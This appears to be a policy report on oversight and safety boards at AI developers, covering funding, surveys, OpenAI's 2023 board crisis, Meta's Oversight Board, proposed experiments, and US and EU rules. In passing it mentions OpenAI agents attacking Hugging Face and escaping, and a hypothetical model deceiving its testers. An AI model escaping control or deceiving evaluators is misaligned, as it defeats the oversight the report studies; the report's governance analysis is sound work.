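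A levy makes the companies pay but gives each less influence. If four companies pay $5 million each, none provides most of the budget. If they pay in proportion to revenue and one has 60% of their combined revenue, it pays $12 million of the $20 million, and the board could hardly survive if that company left. Equal payments avoid this but are harder on small developers.

If the companies all want faster launches, they could agree to shrink the board's budget. The levy should therefore follow a multi-year formula, so that the companies don't vote on it annually. A reserve also helps, because contributions can arrive late. The IFRS Foundation's 2025 financial result depended partly on when some jurisdictions paid, but it had £49.2 million in reserves.

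Legislators could require AI companies to fund a board through a levy. In 2002, after several accounting scandals, Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies and required those companies to help pay for it. A company that disliked the board's findings could not opt out. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves the board's budget, so the board depends on the government's support instead.

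The expert panel convened by California's governor suggested in November 2026 that the state consider choosing which auditor does each evaluation, instead of letting AI companies hire their own. An auditor would then lose much less by writing a harsh report, because the company couldn't give its next evaluation to someone else. The state should also set the fee, or the company could still reward lenient auditors by paying them more. If only two or three auditors were qualified, though, each company would keep getting the same ones, and both sides would still have some reason to stay on good terms.

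The panel also proposed a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a public cloud computing project, rather than to auditors or oversight bodies. A similar surcharge could fund a safety board, but audit fees may be too small to raise enough. A 10% surcharge would raise $20 million a year only if companies spent $200 million a year on audits. Companies could also pay less by ordering fewer audits, unless the law fixed how many they needed. A charge based on revenue would avoid this problem.

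In their 2023 preprint, Schuett and colleagues considered state funding implausible. California's proposals make it somewhat less so, although they are only recommendations and would not fund a board. State funding would also bring political pressure. A governor who wants AI companies to stay in the state might underfund a strict board, and one who is suing a developer might expect the board to help. For evaluations, a board could get much of the benefit of state funding without it by keeping a list of qualified reviewers, assigning them at random, and paying them a fixed fee from money the company has already put in trust.

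## What experience and studies show about the designs

To show that a board design reduces harm, a study must measure outcomes and compare the design with an alternative. Nobody appears to have published such a study of a board at an AI developer. Expert surveys can show which practices informed people favour, and case histories show what happened to particular boards, though a single case rarely reveals why.

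### What experts favoured in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of experts on what AI developers should do. Of the 92 people invited from developers, universities, think tanks and other organisations, 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023, about half of whom worked at developers. The survey had 50 statements, 20 of them optional. The table shows the answers on three structures inside a company, with two other practices for comparison.

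| Practice | Agreed | Disagreed | Didn't know | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk committee of the board of directors | 81.1% | 5.4% | 10.8% | 37 |
| Chief risk officer | 78.9% | 2.6% | 10.5% | 38 |
| Internal audit team | 86.3% | 5.9% | 0% | 51 |
| Pausing development if a model shows dangerous capabilities | 92.2% | 3.9% | 0% | 51 |
| Outside audits of models | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 51 |

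Large majorities supported all three structures, but average agreement across the survey's 50 statements was 85.2%, and of the three, only internal audit exceeded it, slightly. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement. An expert can want a risk committee without wanting it to be able to stop a launch, and the statement about pausing development doesn't specify who would order the pause.

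The survey had no statement about ethics or safety boards. When asked what was missing, two respondents suggested some kind of internal review board, and the list of suggestions also includes independent boards to advise on safety and ethics. The results therefore support the three lines of defence more than they support an ethics board.

On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents from developers rated a risk committee higher than academics did (1.61 against 1.00) and rated internal audit lower (1.12 against 1.73). The groups were small, and none of the differences on individual statements was statistically significant. If these differences are real, people at developers may prefer answering to directors rather than to auditors.

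The survey also predates the crisis at OpenAI later that year and the attack by OpenAI's agents in 2026, either of which could have changed experts' minds. The researchers acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they already knew, and they recommend that future surveys include people from fields such as aviation and nuclear safety. Schuett had himself proposed both internal audit and ethics boards for AI companies.

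Later surveys have covered other topics. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) asked 76 experts about measures against large-scale risks, and at least 91% considered even the lowest-rated measures technically feasible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which risks matter most. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) found that researchers rarely repeat AI surveys in a comparable form, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 governance questions that way.

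A new survey would be more useful if experts had to choose between designs, such as a committee of directors that can delay a release and an external board that can only advise. It could also ask how many votes a delay should require.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Surveys can't show how people behave when oversight requires them to give something up. Google's council and Axon's ethics board failed in informative ways, but neither had any formal power. OpenAI's nonprofit board of directors could dismiss the chief executive, and on 17 November 2023 four of its six members did.

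The directors also removed Sam Altman from the board, and said publicly only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Greg Brockman, the company's president and the sixth director, resigned the same day. Most employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although he had voted for the dismissal. Within five days Altman had a deal to return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

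Four directors remained once Altman and Brockman were gone. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three had a majority for the dismissal, and no court had ruled against them. They gave way because they could have ended up in control of a company with hardly any employees.

Helen Toner, one of the four, attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust. According to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), she said in an interview that the directors learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. She also accused Altman of withholding information, sometimes lying to the directors, and misinforming them about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the directors could not have judged whether those processes worked, whatever their formal powers.

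OpenAI's new directors hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to review the events. In March 2024 the company published a summary, which also blamed a breakdown in trust but, unlike the earlier account, concluded that Altman's conduct had not made his removal necessary. It said that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not prompted the decision. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, argues that the inquiry looked too narrowly at possible crimes, and criticises the failure to release a report.

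Others attribute Altman's firing to a struggle for control of the board of directors. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, and Altman reportedly tried to have her removed. That attempt may have caused the firing, or it may have confirmed doubts the directors already had. Many people at the time also suspected a dispute between caution and commercial speed, but the law firm's review rejected that explanation.

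These explanations suggest different lessons for board design. If Altman misled the directors, they needed their own sources of information, such as an internal audit team that reported to them. If the dismissal resulted mainly from a personal conflict, an outside investigation before the vote might have prevented a mistake. A rule requiring five of the six votes would have prevented the dismissal in either case, even if it was justified.

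The reversal has several explanations too. Employees may have been loyal to Altman, but they were also about to sell shares at a high valuation, which gave them a financial reason to want him back. The directors' refusal to give details made it harder for anyone to support them. Robison (2023) notes that Toner quickly got a bad reputation online for her part in the dismissal, which could discourage other directors from using a similar power.

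One case can't separate these causes, but it shows that a legal right to replace the chief executive may be of little use if the staff would leave with him. The case is weaker evidence about the power to delay a launch, which OpenAI's later safety committee has. Employees would have less reason to revolt against a 30-day hold than against Altman's dismissal, which threatened the company's survival. In November 2025 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's new safety commitments could matter a great deal or be mere "words on paper".

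### A review that controlled research money

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review examined AI research that the university's AI institute wanted to fund. Researchers could not receive their grants until the review was complete. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the program's first year in *ESR*.

Applicants wrote a statement, usually a page or longer, about the risks their project posed to society and how they would address them. At least two professors, one of them from a complementary field, then read the proposal and scored their concern from 1 to 5. The panel met to discuss the most worrying projects and asked some researchers to respond in writing or change their plans. It then sent a recommendation to the institute, which made the final decision.

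The panel reviewed 41 proposals, six large and 35 small. It asked for a further response on all six large ones and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. At least one panel member had wanted to veto several projects.

Some researchers made specific commitments. After the panel asked whether AI tutors would replace teachers, the team building them promised to design them for use with a teacher in the room. Another team wanted to detect stress at work, and the panel worried that employers could use this to monitor staff. The researchers agreed to explain their privacy protections in every paper, so that others might copy them. This promise is a much weaker safeguard, because a company that later sells the technology can ignore the protections.

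Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey, and 58% of respondents said the review had influenced their project's design. All were willing to go through it again, although 37% of those who had not had to respond to the panel would go through another review only if required. Of 16 researchers interviewed, only four could name a concrete change they had made. Six others expected to make changes later, and one had already collected the data that concerned the panel.

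The gap between 58% and four out of 16 is a reason not to rely on whether people feel that a review influenced them. Bernstein and colleagues also had no comparison group and didn't measure attitudes beforehand. A few researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review. The study shows that researchers will tolerate a compulsory review and that some will change their plans, but it doesn't show that the changes prevented harm.

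Stanford has kept the review going. By November 2024 it had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million in research funding, according to Stanford HAI, the AI institute that funded the first projects.

The timing of the review would also work well at a company. A developer could withhold computing power from a project until a board had reviewed it, so that the review happens while the plan is still easy to change. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), a study of ethics concerns about papers that researchers resubmit to conferences, also recommends early review, because the experiments may be finished by the time reviewers see a full paper.

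Applicants responded to Stanford's first instructions by naming risks and then arguing that they were unlikely. The organisers corrected the instructions to require applicants to say what they would do about each risk. A safety board could require the same of a team that proposes a new model.

The relationship between the reviewers and the people they review is harder to reproduce at a company. Stanford's institute could withhold a grant without losing anything, and the researchers could look for money elsewhere. At a company, the managers who control the computing power also want the product. They may have promised investors a launch date, so unlike Stanford's funder, they have a reason to overrule a board. A professor can also judge a research plan from a short statement, but a safety board has to examine test records that the company may not want to hand over.

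Most interviewees thought the panel should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, but several wanted this only as a last resort. One medical researcher questioned how much authority the panel should have if it suffers no consequences when a project it approved turns out to be harmful. Because the panel rejected no proposals, the trial could not show whether researchers would still support it after a rejection.

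### The Oversight Board's adoption rate

Meta's Oversight Board has a much longer record than any safety board. Yoshino and Lemos count more than 200 binding decisions on posts and more than 300 non-binding recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations fully or partly.

Meta's *Q3/2022 Key Highlights* (2022) also gives a figure of 75%, but this is the share of 130 recommendations that the company had committed to implement or was still "exploring the feasibility" of implementing. A recommendation that Meta studied and later dropped would still have counted towards that figure.

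More detailed figures suggest slower progress. For the second half of 2025, Meta listed 73 recommendations on its policies and their enforcement, of which 13 were complete and 47 in progress. Most of the rest were long-term work. These figures don't contradict the board's 75%, since the list probably leaves out recommendations that Meta had finished earlier. But they show that a company can promise to adopt a recommendation well before it carries it out.

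Meta benefits from looking responsive and the board benefits from looking influential, so a count of the recommendations Meta has carried out, made by someone independent of both, would be valuable. Nobody seems to have published a full one. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* lists every recommendation with the company's commitment and its progress. Two researchers could use that list to judge separately whether Meta did what the board asked, then compare their answers and check a sample against Meta's actual rules.

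Even a perfect count of the recommendations a company adopts would not measure how much harm the board prevented. Suppose a safety board asks a company to publish three policy documents and delay one dangerous model. If the company publishes the documents but releases the model, it has adopted 75% of the recommendations and the danger remains. A board can also raise its adoption rate by asking for less, and a company may adopt changes it had already planned.

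Meta's *Tracking the Oversight Board's Impact* reports assessments of what happened after a change, but Meta does most of them with its own internal data. The board's data team checks only some of the changes. Meta says in its *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that the board's recommendations have especially helped it remove fewer posts by mistake.

Mistakes in content moderation are common enough to count, but serious accidents with AI models are so rare that waiting for them is a poor way to find out which safety board works. If a board halved a developer's accidents from one every two years to one every four, the developer would expect 2.5 accidents over ten years instead of five, a difference that could easily be due to luck.

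### Testing a board before relying on it

Simulated release decisions would give results much faster. Researchers could write test records for 12 fictional models and plant a serious flaw in six of them, such as successful attacks that someone had discarded as technical errors. Boards of five volunteers with relevant expertise would then decide which models to delay. Since the researchers would know which models were dangerous, they could count how many of those each board approved and how many safe ones it delayed.

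*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a similar experiment with court cases. Participants reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes to decide whether each met a list of legal requirements. Two groups saw the same files, but only one also saw an AI system's recommendations. If participants ran out of time, the website marked the remaining requirements as satisfied. A release experiment could test the effect of such a default by having unfinished reviews lead to a release for half of the boards and a delay for the others.

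Voting thresholds are easier to test, because researchers can recount the same votes under different rules. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) uses this approach in an exercise based on the attack on Hugging Face. It has different judges rule on each of 378 recorded player moves, using the same dice roll, and counts how often the outcome changes. The researchers also wrote down their predictions before seeing any results, which made surprises harder to explain away.

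A recount assumes that members would vote the same way under every rule, but someone who knows that two votes are enough for a delay might be more reluctant to cast one. To check this, researchers would have to assign boards to different rules at random. If the true detection rates were 68% with three votes and 91% with two, as in the earlier illustration, researchers would need about 45 decisions on dangerous models under each rule to detect the difference reliably. If each board reviewed six dangerous models, this would take eight boards per rule, or 80 volunteers in total. The real number would be somewhat higher, because a board that misses one flaw is more likely to miss another.

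The same experiment could measure how often members make the same mistake, which the earlier illustration assumed. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) studies this with 174,384 votes by AI systems, and allows the overlap between members' errors to depend on the true answer. This matters for a safety board because its members might disagree about safe models yet all overlook the same well-hidden danger. AI systems are convenient for a first test, but people make different mistakes, so the numbers may not carry over to a human board.

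Researchers could also test whether board members trust the company too much. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026), simulated boards of AI agents vote on proposals that appear once labeled as human-written and once labeled as AI-written. The text is identical, so any difference in the votes comes from the label. A similar experiment could show safety board members the same test results, attributed either to the company's researchers or to an outside security firm.

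Another question is whether the public would accept a board's decisions. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022) showed people decisions about social media posts, made by a panel of experts, a jury, paid contractors or an algorithm, and asked how satisfied they were with the process. A similar survey about model releases could show which kind of board people trust, but people may trust a board that makes bad decisions.

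The main weakness of all these simulations is that nobody's job or fortune depends on the result. Volunteers don't have to face an angry chief executive, and no company has to follow their decisions. Researchers can use simulations to compare voting rules, defaults and briefings, but could not have used them to predict that OpenAI's employees would threaten to leave.

Some of this has to be tested inside a real company. With the directors' consent, an auditor could plant a flaw in the records for an actual release and see whether the safety board finds it before launch. The auditor would have to reveal the flaw afterwards, whatever the board decided. A company could also introduce its board gradually, choosing at random which projects it reviews first, and compare how many known problems remain at launch in reviewed and unreviewed projects. Stanford could have done the same with its 35 small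 grants.

Researchers should also follow each concern after the board raises it. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* found that concerns about a paper often came from one reviewer, and warns that they can disappear when the paper is submitted elsewhere. The same could happen at a developer if a team withdraws a model and reintroduces it months later under a new name. A company could also practise a hold as it would a fire drill. The board would order the hold without warning the product team, and the auditors would time how long it takes every team to stop using the model.

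## Commitments and laws that require oversight committees

A company can practise a hold only if it has given someone the power to order one, and most of the designs let the company decide whether to do that. Governments have started pressing companies to grant this power. The attorneys general of California and Delaware did so in their 2025 agreements with OpenAI, and other commitments and laws cover several developers at once.

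| Instrument | Whom it covers | Body it requires | What that body can do | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | An independent committee of directors | Receive reports and see that the company fixes problems | Nothing under the accord |
| EU code of practice, Safety and Security chapter | Developers that signed it | Normally a committee of directors or an independent council | Oversee risk management | Closer scrutiny, and fines if the company also breaks the EU's AI Act |
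| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | None | Whatever the company chooses | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Broadly the same developers | None | Whatever the company chooses | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page accord, including all four of its "layers of controls and audits".

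Each company promises to run internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator separately assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and has to "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

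This wording gives the committee a duty but no particular power. It contains no voting rule and does not mention stopping a release. The National Law Review also finds nothing on how the committee should operate or what it must do when an auditor reports a serious problem. A committee could arguably keep the promise either by holding a model back until the company repaired a fault or by letting the launch go ahead and asking for a repair plan.

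The accord lets each company decide whether to require the committee's approval for every launch. It also doesn't define "independent", so a company could appoint directors who aren't employees but hold millions of dollars of its shares.

The internal team has a similar problem. The accord seems to treat the team's members as internal auditors, but it makes them responsible for both finding faults and making sure the company fixes them, so they could end up auditing their own work. A company could probably satisfy the accord with a risk department and no internal audit.

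Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies did not agree on a common government-appointed external auditor or a single testing method. They also have no duty to publish the results. Six companies could therefore each hire a different auditor and use a different test, and outsiders could not tell which company had the weakest controls.

A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty, and no federal agency supervises compliance. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Other laws might still apply. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, for example if a developer advertised an independent committee that didn't exist. It would have a much harder case against a developer whose committee existed but did nothing.

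The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. If Congress copied the accord's wording into law, companies would be required to have a committee, but the committee would be no stronger than it is under the accord.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about who should do what. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its Safety and Security chapter is for developers of the most capable models, which under the Act are generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

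The chapter divides responsibility for large-scale risks in much the same way as the three lines of defence. A signatory normally satisfies it by making these assignments:

- A committee of directors, such as a risk or audit committee, oversees risk management. A suitable independent body, such as a council or board, can do this instead.
- Executives in charge of research or products manage the risks that their work creates.
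- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not also run the business that creates the risk.
- A chief audit executive or someone similar checks that the whole process is adequate.

Smaller companies can give the oversight role to a single director. Larger ones can depart from the list if they show that another arrangement achieves the same thing, so they don't strictly need a committee, though having one is the safest way to comply.

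The code lets a developer meet its commitment with an independent council or board, such as the external board Schuett and colleagues describe, while the accord accepts only a committee of directors. The code also makes directors and senior management responsible for ensuring that the people with these roles have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company that gave its committee no budget would break the code but could still comply with the accord.

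Under the code, a signatory must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and may not release or continue developing a model whose risks exceed that level. The code doesn't assign this rule to the committee. A company can let its chief executive judge whether a model exceeds the level while the committee oversees the process. If they disagree about a model, the company's own rules determine whose decision stands.

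The code also requires independent outside evaluators to test a model, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe enough or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is reasonable while there are few evaluators, but it will be harder to justify as the field grows.

A developer that ignored the code would have to convince the European Commission that it complied with the AI Act in some other way, but it wouldn't be fined for ignoring the code alone. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion. The fine would be for failing to control risks as the Act requires, and a missing committee would mostly be evidence of that failure.

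### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure but does not require any particular committee. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, their internal governance and their use of outside evaluators. A company could meet the governance disclosure requirement by describing either a powerful safety board or a monthly meeting of two managers.

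California's SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company's framework requires a safety board to approve each launch, and the company launches a model without that approval, the state's attorney general can sue. SB 53 can therefore give a voluntary oversight body some legal protection.

The protection is weak, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, a three-month delay cost a developer $100 million in sales, or about $1.1 million a day, so a developer that ignored the board would recover the maximum penalty for one violation within a day. A company could also remove the board from its framework, as long as it published the new version with a justification within 30 days. This is still better than a private resolution, because outsiders would learn that the board had lost its power.

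SB 53 gives directors one source of information that management can't simply stop. Large developers must let employees report dangers anonymously and share these reports and the company's responses with officers and directors every quarter. A safety committee of directors would receive them automatically, but an external board would need a contract entitling it to copies.

As amended in 2026, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. It also relies on published frameworks and requires neither a committee of directors nor an outside audit. It does set up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to supervise large developers. These developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

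Illinois's SB 315 appears to go further than both laws by requiring an outside audit. The auditor would check a developer's claims about its safety measures, but the bill would not change who decides whether to release a model.

California has also begun to prepare for more auditing. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, according to Random Lengths News. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems. AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors and standards for their independence and integrity. The laws address a gap in the White House accord, which lets each company decide who counts as an auditor.

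### The California expert panel

The panel that Newsom convened that autumn wanted to make independent testing compulsory. Its four members were Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; and Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer. Under the panel's recommendations, published on 18 November 2026, the state would set baseline standards, and independent testers would examine models throughout training, development and deployment.

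The panel also proposed licensing auditors. The state could revoke the licence of any auditor that lacked expertise or became too close to the companies it audits. This would give auditors a reason not to be lenient just to keep a client.

According to Jefferson Public Radio, the panel recommended a shutdown power that state officials could use when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. A safety board would normally act earlier, by delaying a release, and could do so over a concern that fell well short of an emergency. The state's order would be much harder to ignore, but officials would first have to find out about the danger.

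The panel would shorten California's deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. If the current rule covered the escape of OpenAI's agent on 20 September, the company had until 5 October to report the escape, four days after the company resumed training. With a 48-hour deadline, the state would have known by 22 September and could have asked, before training restarted, what would be different.

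None of the panel's recommendations that Jefferson Public Radio lists would require a committee of directors or an ethics board. The panel relies instead on outside testers and public officials, who don't share responsibility for the company's profits. But if a test result were worrying but not an emergency, the company would still decide what to do.

So far these are only proposals. California's legislators return on 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work with them on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". Newsom's panel also wanted whistleblower protections to cover contractors and former employees, which would matter to oversight bodies whose members or staff work under contract.

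### The planned standards body

Some developers want the industry to write its own standards. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), citing a report by The Information, describes a planned body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would turn the three companies' public safety commitments into practical benchmarks and help developers test advanced models before release. The companies had approached two former White House advisers, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, about leading it.

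The body would be independent of the government, which limits what it could enforce. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, had earlier proposed a standards body with US government backing and compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine them or expel them from the industry. It can do this largely because federal law requires most brokers to join. Without such a law, a developer expelled from an AI standards body could keep releasing models.

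It would also lack some of the largest developers. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argues that companies should treat safety as an engineering problem and solve it themselves. Four days after ETV Bharat's report, both companies signed the White House accord, whose signatories agree to meet regularly to establish standards. Meta and Nvidia may have found that easier to accept because the meetings don't create a separate organisation that could judge them.

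The three founders were also considering whether the body should assess models itself. This would save time and put scarce experts in one place. But if a model passed the body's test and then caused harm, the body would have to investigate whether its own test had been too weak.

### What auditors and standards bodies cannot decide

In the earlier cyber example, a hypothetical company decided that a model could be in the most dangerous tier if it broke into 5 of 20 test systems. A standards body could set that threshold for every developer, so that no company could choose a more convenient one. The body would set it before knowing whose launch it might delay, which would protect the body from some of the pressure that a company's own board faces. But because it sets the threshold in advance, it could easily miss a danger that first appears in a new model.

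An auditor finds out what happened. For example, it could discover that the research team had discarded two successful attacks and report that the real result was 5. If the evidence showed only 4, an auditor required to apply the standard strictly would report that the model was below the threshold, perhaps warning that better tools might change the result.

An oversight body with delay authority can act on that warning. It can hold the model back at 4 because the tests were too short, or release it at 5 with strong safeguards. Standards and tests always leave some cases unclear, so someone has to have this discretion. Without an oversight body, management still makes the difficult decisions, even if the company has a respected auditor and a detailed standard.

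### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's four embedded assessors are auditors in this sense, and none of them can hold back a model. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessors' work supports the company's commitments under the White House accord.

Their tasks are fairly narrow. Apollo will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to study covert behaviour, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will monitor and debug training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

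In September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the assessments but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This is a serious omission, because the accord's external auditor is supposed to assess whether a company's controls work as intended. A second METR study, of OpenAI's monitoring systems, would come closer to checking this, but METR and OpenAI have not yet agreed on its scope.

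Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve the assessors' staff and often choose which employees they meet. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Transluce's account confirms that OpenAI approves its team and screens it for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI has a good reason to screen people who will see its most valuable secrets, but an oversight body could do the screening instead, so that OpenAI couldn't use it to keep out a critic. Boise State Public Radio reports that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

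The publication rules are better than a simple right of veto. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not merely unfavourable findings. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would at least know where to be suspicious.

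Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired think the structure still makes it easy to hide things. They have reason to criticize their former employer, but they also worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so they know how such an inquiry can go wrong.

OpenAI has less financial leverage over Transluce than usual, because Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing power, equipment and a place to work. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and the two sides intend to follow it with a longer assessment in early 2027, on terms they have not yet settled. Transluce still has some reason to avoid disputes during the pilot, because it hopes for broader access afterward, which OpenAI controls.

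If Transluce and OpenAI disagree, Transluce first takes the matter to its contact at OpenAI. The matter can then go to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that is not enough, Transluce can raise its concerns with the committee directly. This gives an outside evaluator a way to bypass management, which few published designs describe in any detail. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its rules for all four assessors.

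Transluce's description includes no deadline for resolving a dispute. If an argument about access took three weeks, half of the pilot would be over. The agreement could fix this by extending the assessment by the length of the dispute. It is also unclear whether the committee can order OpenAI to provide access. The committee's power under the California agreement to require safety measures might be broad enough, but nobody appears to have tested it this way.

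The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the committee may learn things that the public does not. For example, the committee might read that an unreleased model deceives its testers. It could then halt the release, but if it did nothing, Transluce could not tell the public what the committee had known.

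## Which recommendations developers have adopted

OpenAI's committee is one of the few oversight bodies at a frontier developer whose powers appear in a public document. The table below compares ten common recommendations from the published designs with the arrangements at six companies in early December 2026.

A recommendation counts as adopted if a governing document or public commitment contains it. "Partly" includes rules that apply to something other than AI models, such as Facebook posts. "Announced" means that the company has promised the arrangement but is not known to have set it up. "Not found" means that no public document is known to contain the recommendation, though the arrangement may still exist. "Open" means that it is unsettled whether the company has adopted the recommendation. Half of the open cells concern how members of internal committees join, leave and vote, which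 companies seldom publish.

| Recommendation | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body separate from management | Adopted: committee announcement, Sept 2024 | Adopted: company charter, 2023 | Announced: accord timetable, Dec 2026 | Partly, content only: Oversight Board charter, 2019 | Partly: responsible AI report, May 2024 | Announced: accord timetable, Dec 2026 |
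| Separate legal entity | Partly: California agreement, Oct 2025 | Adopted: trust, 2023 | Not found: safety framework, 2025 | Partly, content only: charter, 2019 | Not found: safety framework, 2025 | Not found: safety framework, 2025 |
| Written delay power | Adopted: California agreement, Oct 2025 | Partly: scaling policy, July 2026 | Partly: safety framework, Feb 2025 | Open | Partly: joint board with OpenAI, reported 2024 | Open |
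| Binding decisions with a stated override | Partly: California agreement, Oct 2025 | Partly: rule for dissolving the trust, Nov 2026 | Open | Partly, content only: charter, 2019 | Open | Open |
| Members choose successors | Not found | Adopted: trust's rules, 2023 | Open | Partly, content only: charter, 2019 | Open | Open |
| Removal only for cause | Not found | Not found | Open | Partly, content only: charter, 2019 | Open | Open |
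| Published voting and quorum rules | Not found | Not found | Open | Partly, content only: bylaws, 2023 | Open | Open |
| Funding the company can't withdraw | Partly: foundation's stake, Oct 2025 | Not found | Open | Partly, content only: payments, 2019 and 2022 | Open | Open |
| Own staff and outside experts | Partly: assessors' terms, Nov 2026 | Partly: scaling policy, July 2026 | Announced: accord timetable, Dec 2026 | Partly, content only: annual report, 2025 | Open | Announced: accord timetable, Dec 2026 |
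| Directors' risk committee with internal audit | Partly: California agreement, Oct 2025 | Partly: share filing, Oct 2026 | Partly: audit committee charter, 2024 | Partly: audit and risk committee charter, 2025 | Partly: responsible AI report, May 2024 | Announced: accord timetable, Dec 2026 |

Only five of the 60 cells show full adoption, two at OpenAI and three at Anthropic. The totals do not rank the developers, because the recommendations differ in importance. For example, the power to hold back a model does more to prevent a dangerous release than a rule about who fills a vacancy.

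The December 2026 entries come from a meeting where the White House and the companies that signed its accord agreed on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. The companies "will aim" to have an independent committee of directors meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance.

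This order lets management choose the auditor before the committee that will receive the auditor's reports has met, so the committee should at least be able to replace the auditor after the first year.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's committee has stronger written authority over releases than any other body in the table. But no public document explains how it votes, who picks its members or when they can lose their seats. Someone who controlled the appointments could weaken the committee without changing its written authority.

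Funding should be less of a problem for the committee. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts the OpenAI Foundation's stake in the for-profit company at $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. An annual budget of $20 million would be about 0.015% of that, and the company could not take the stake back. However, the foundation is not known to have reserved any money for the committee.

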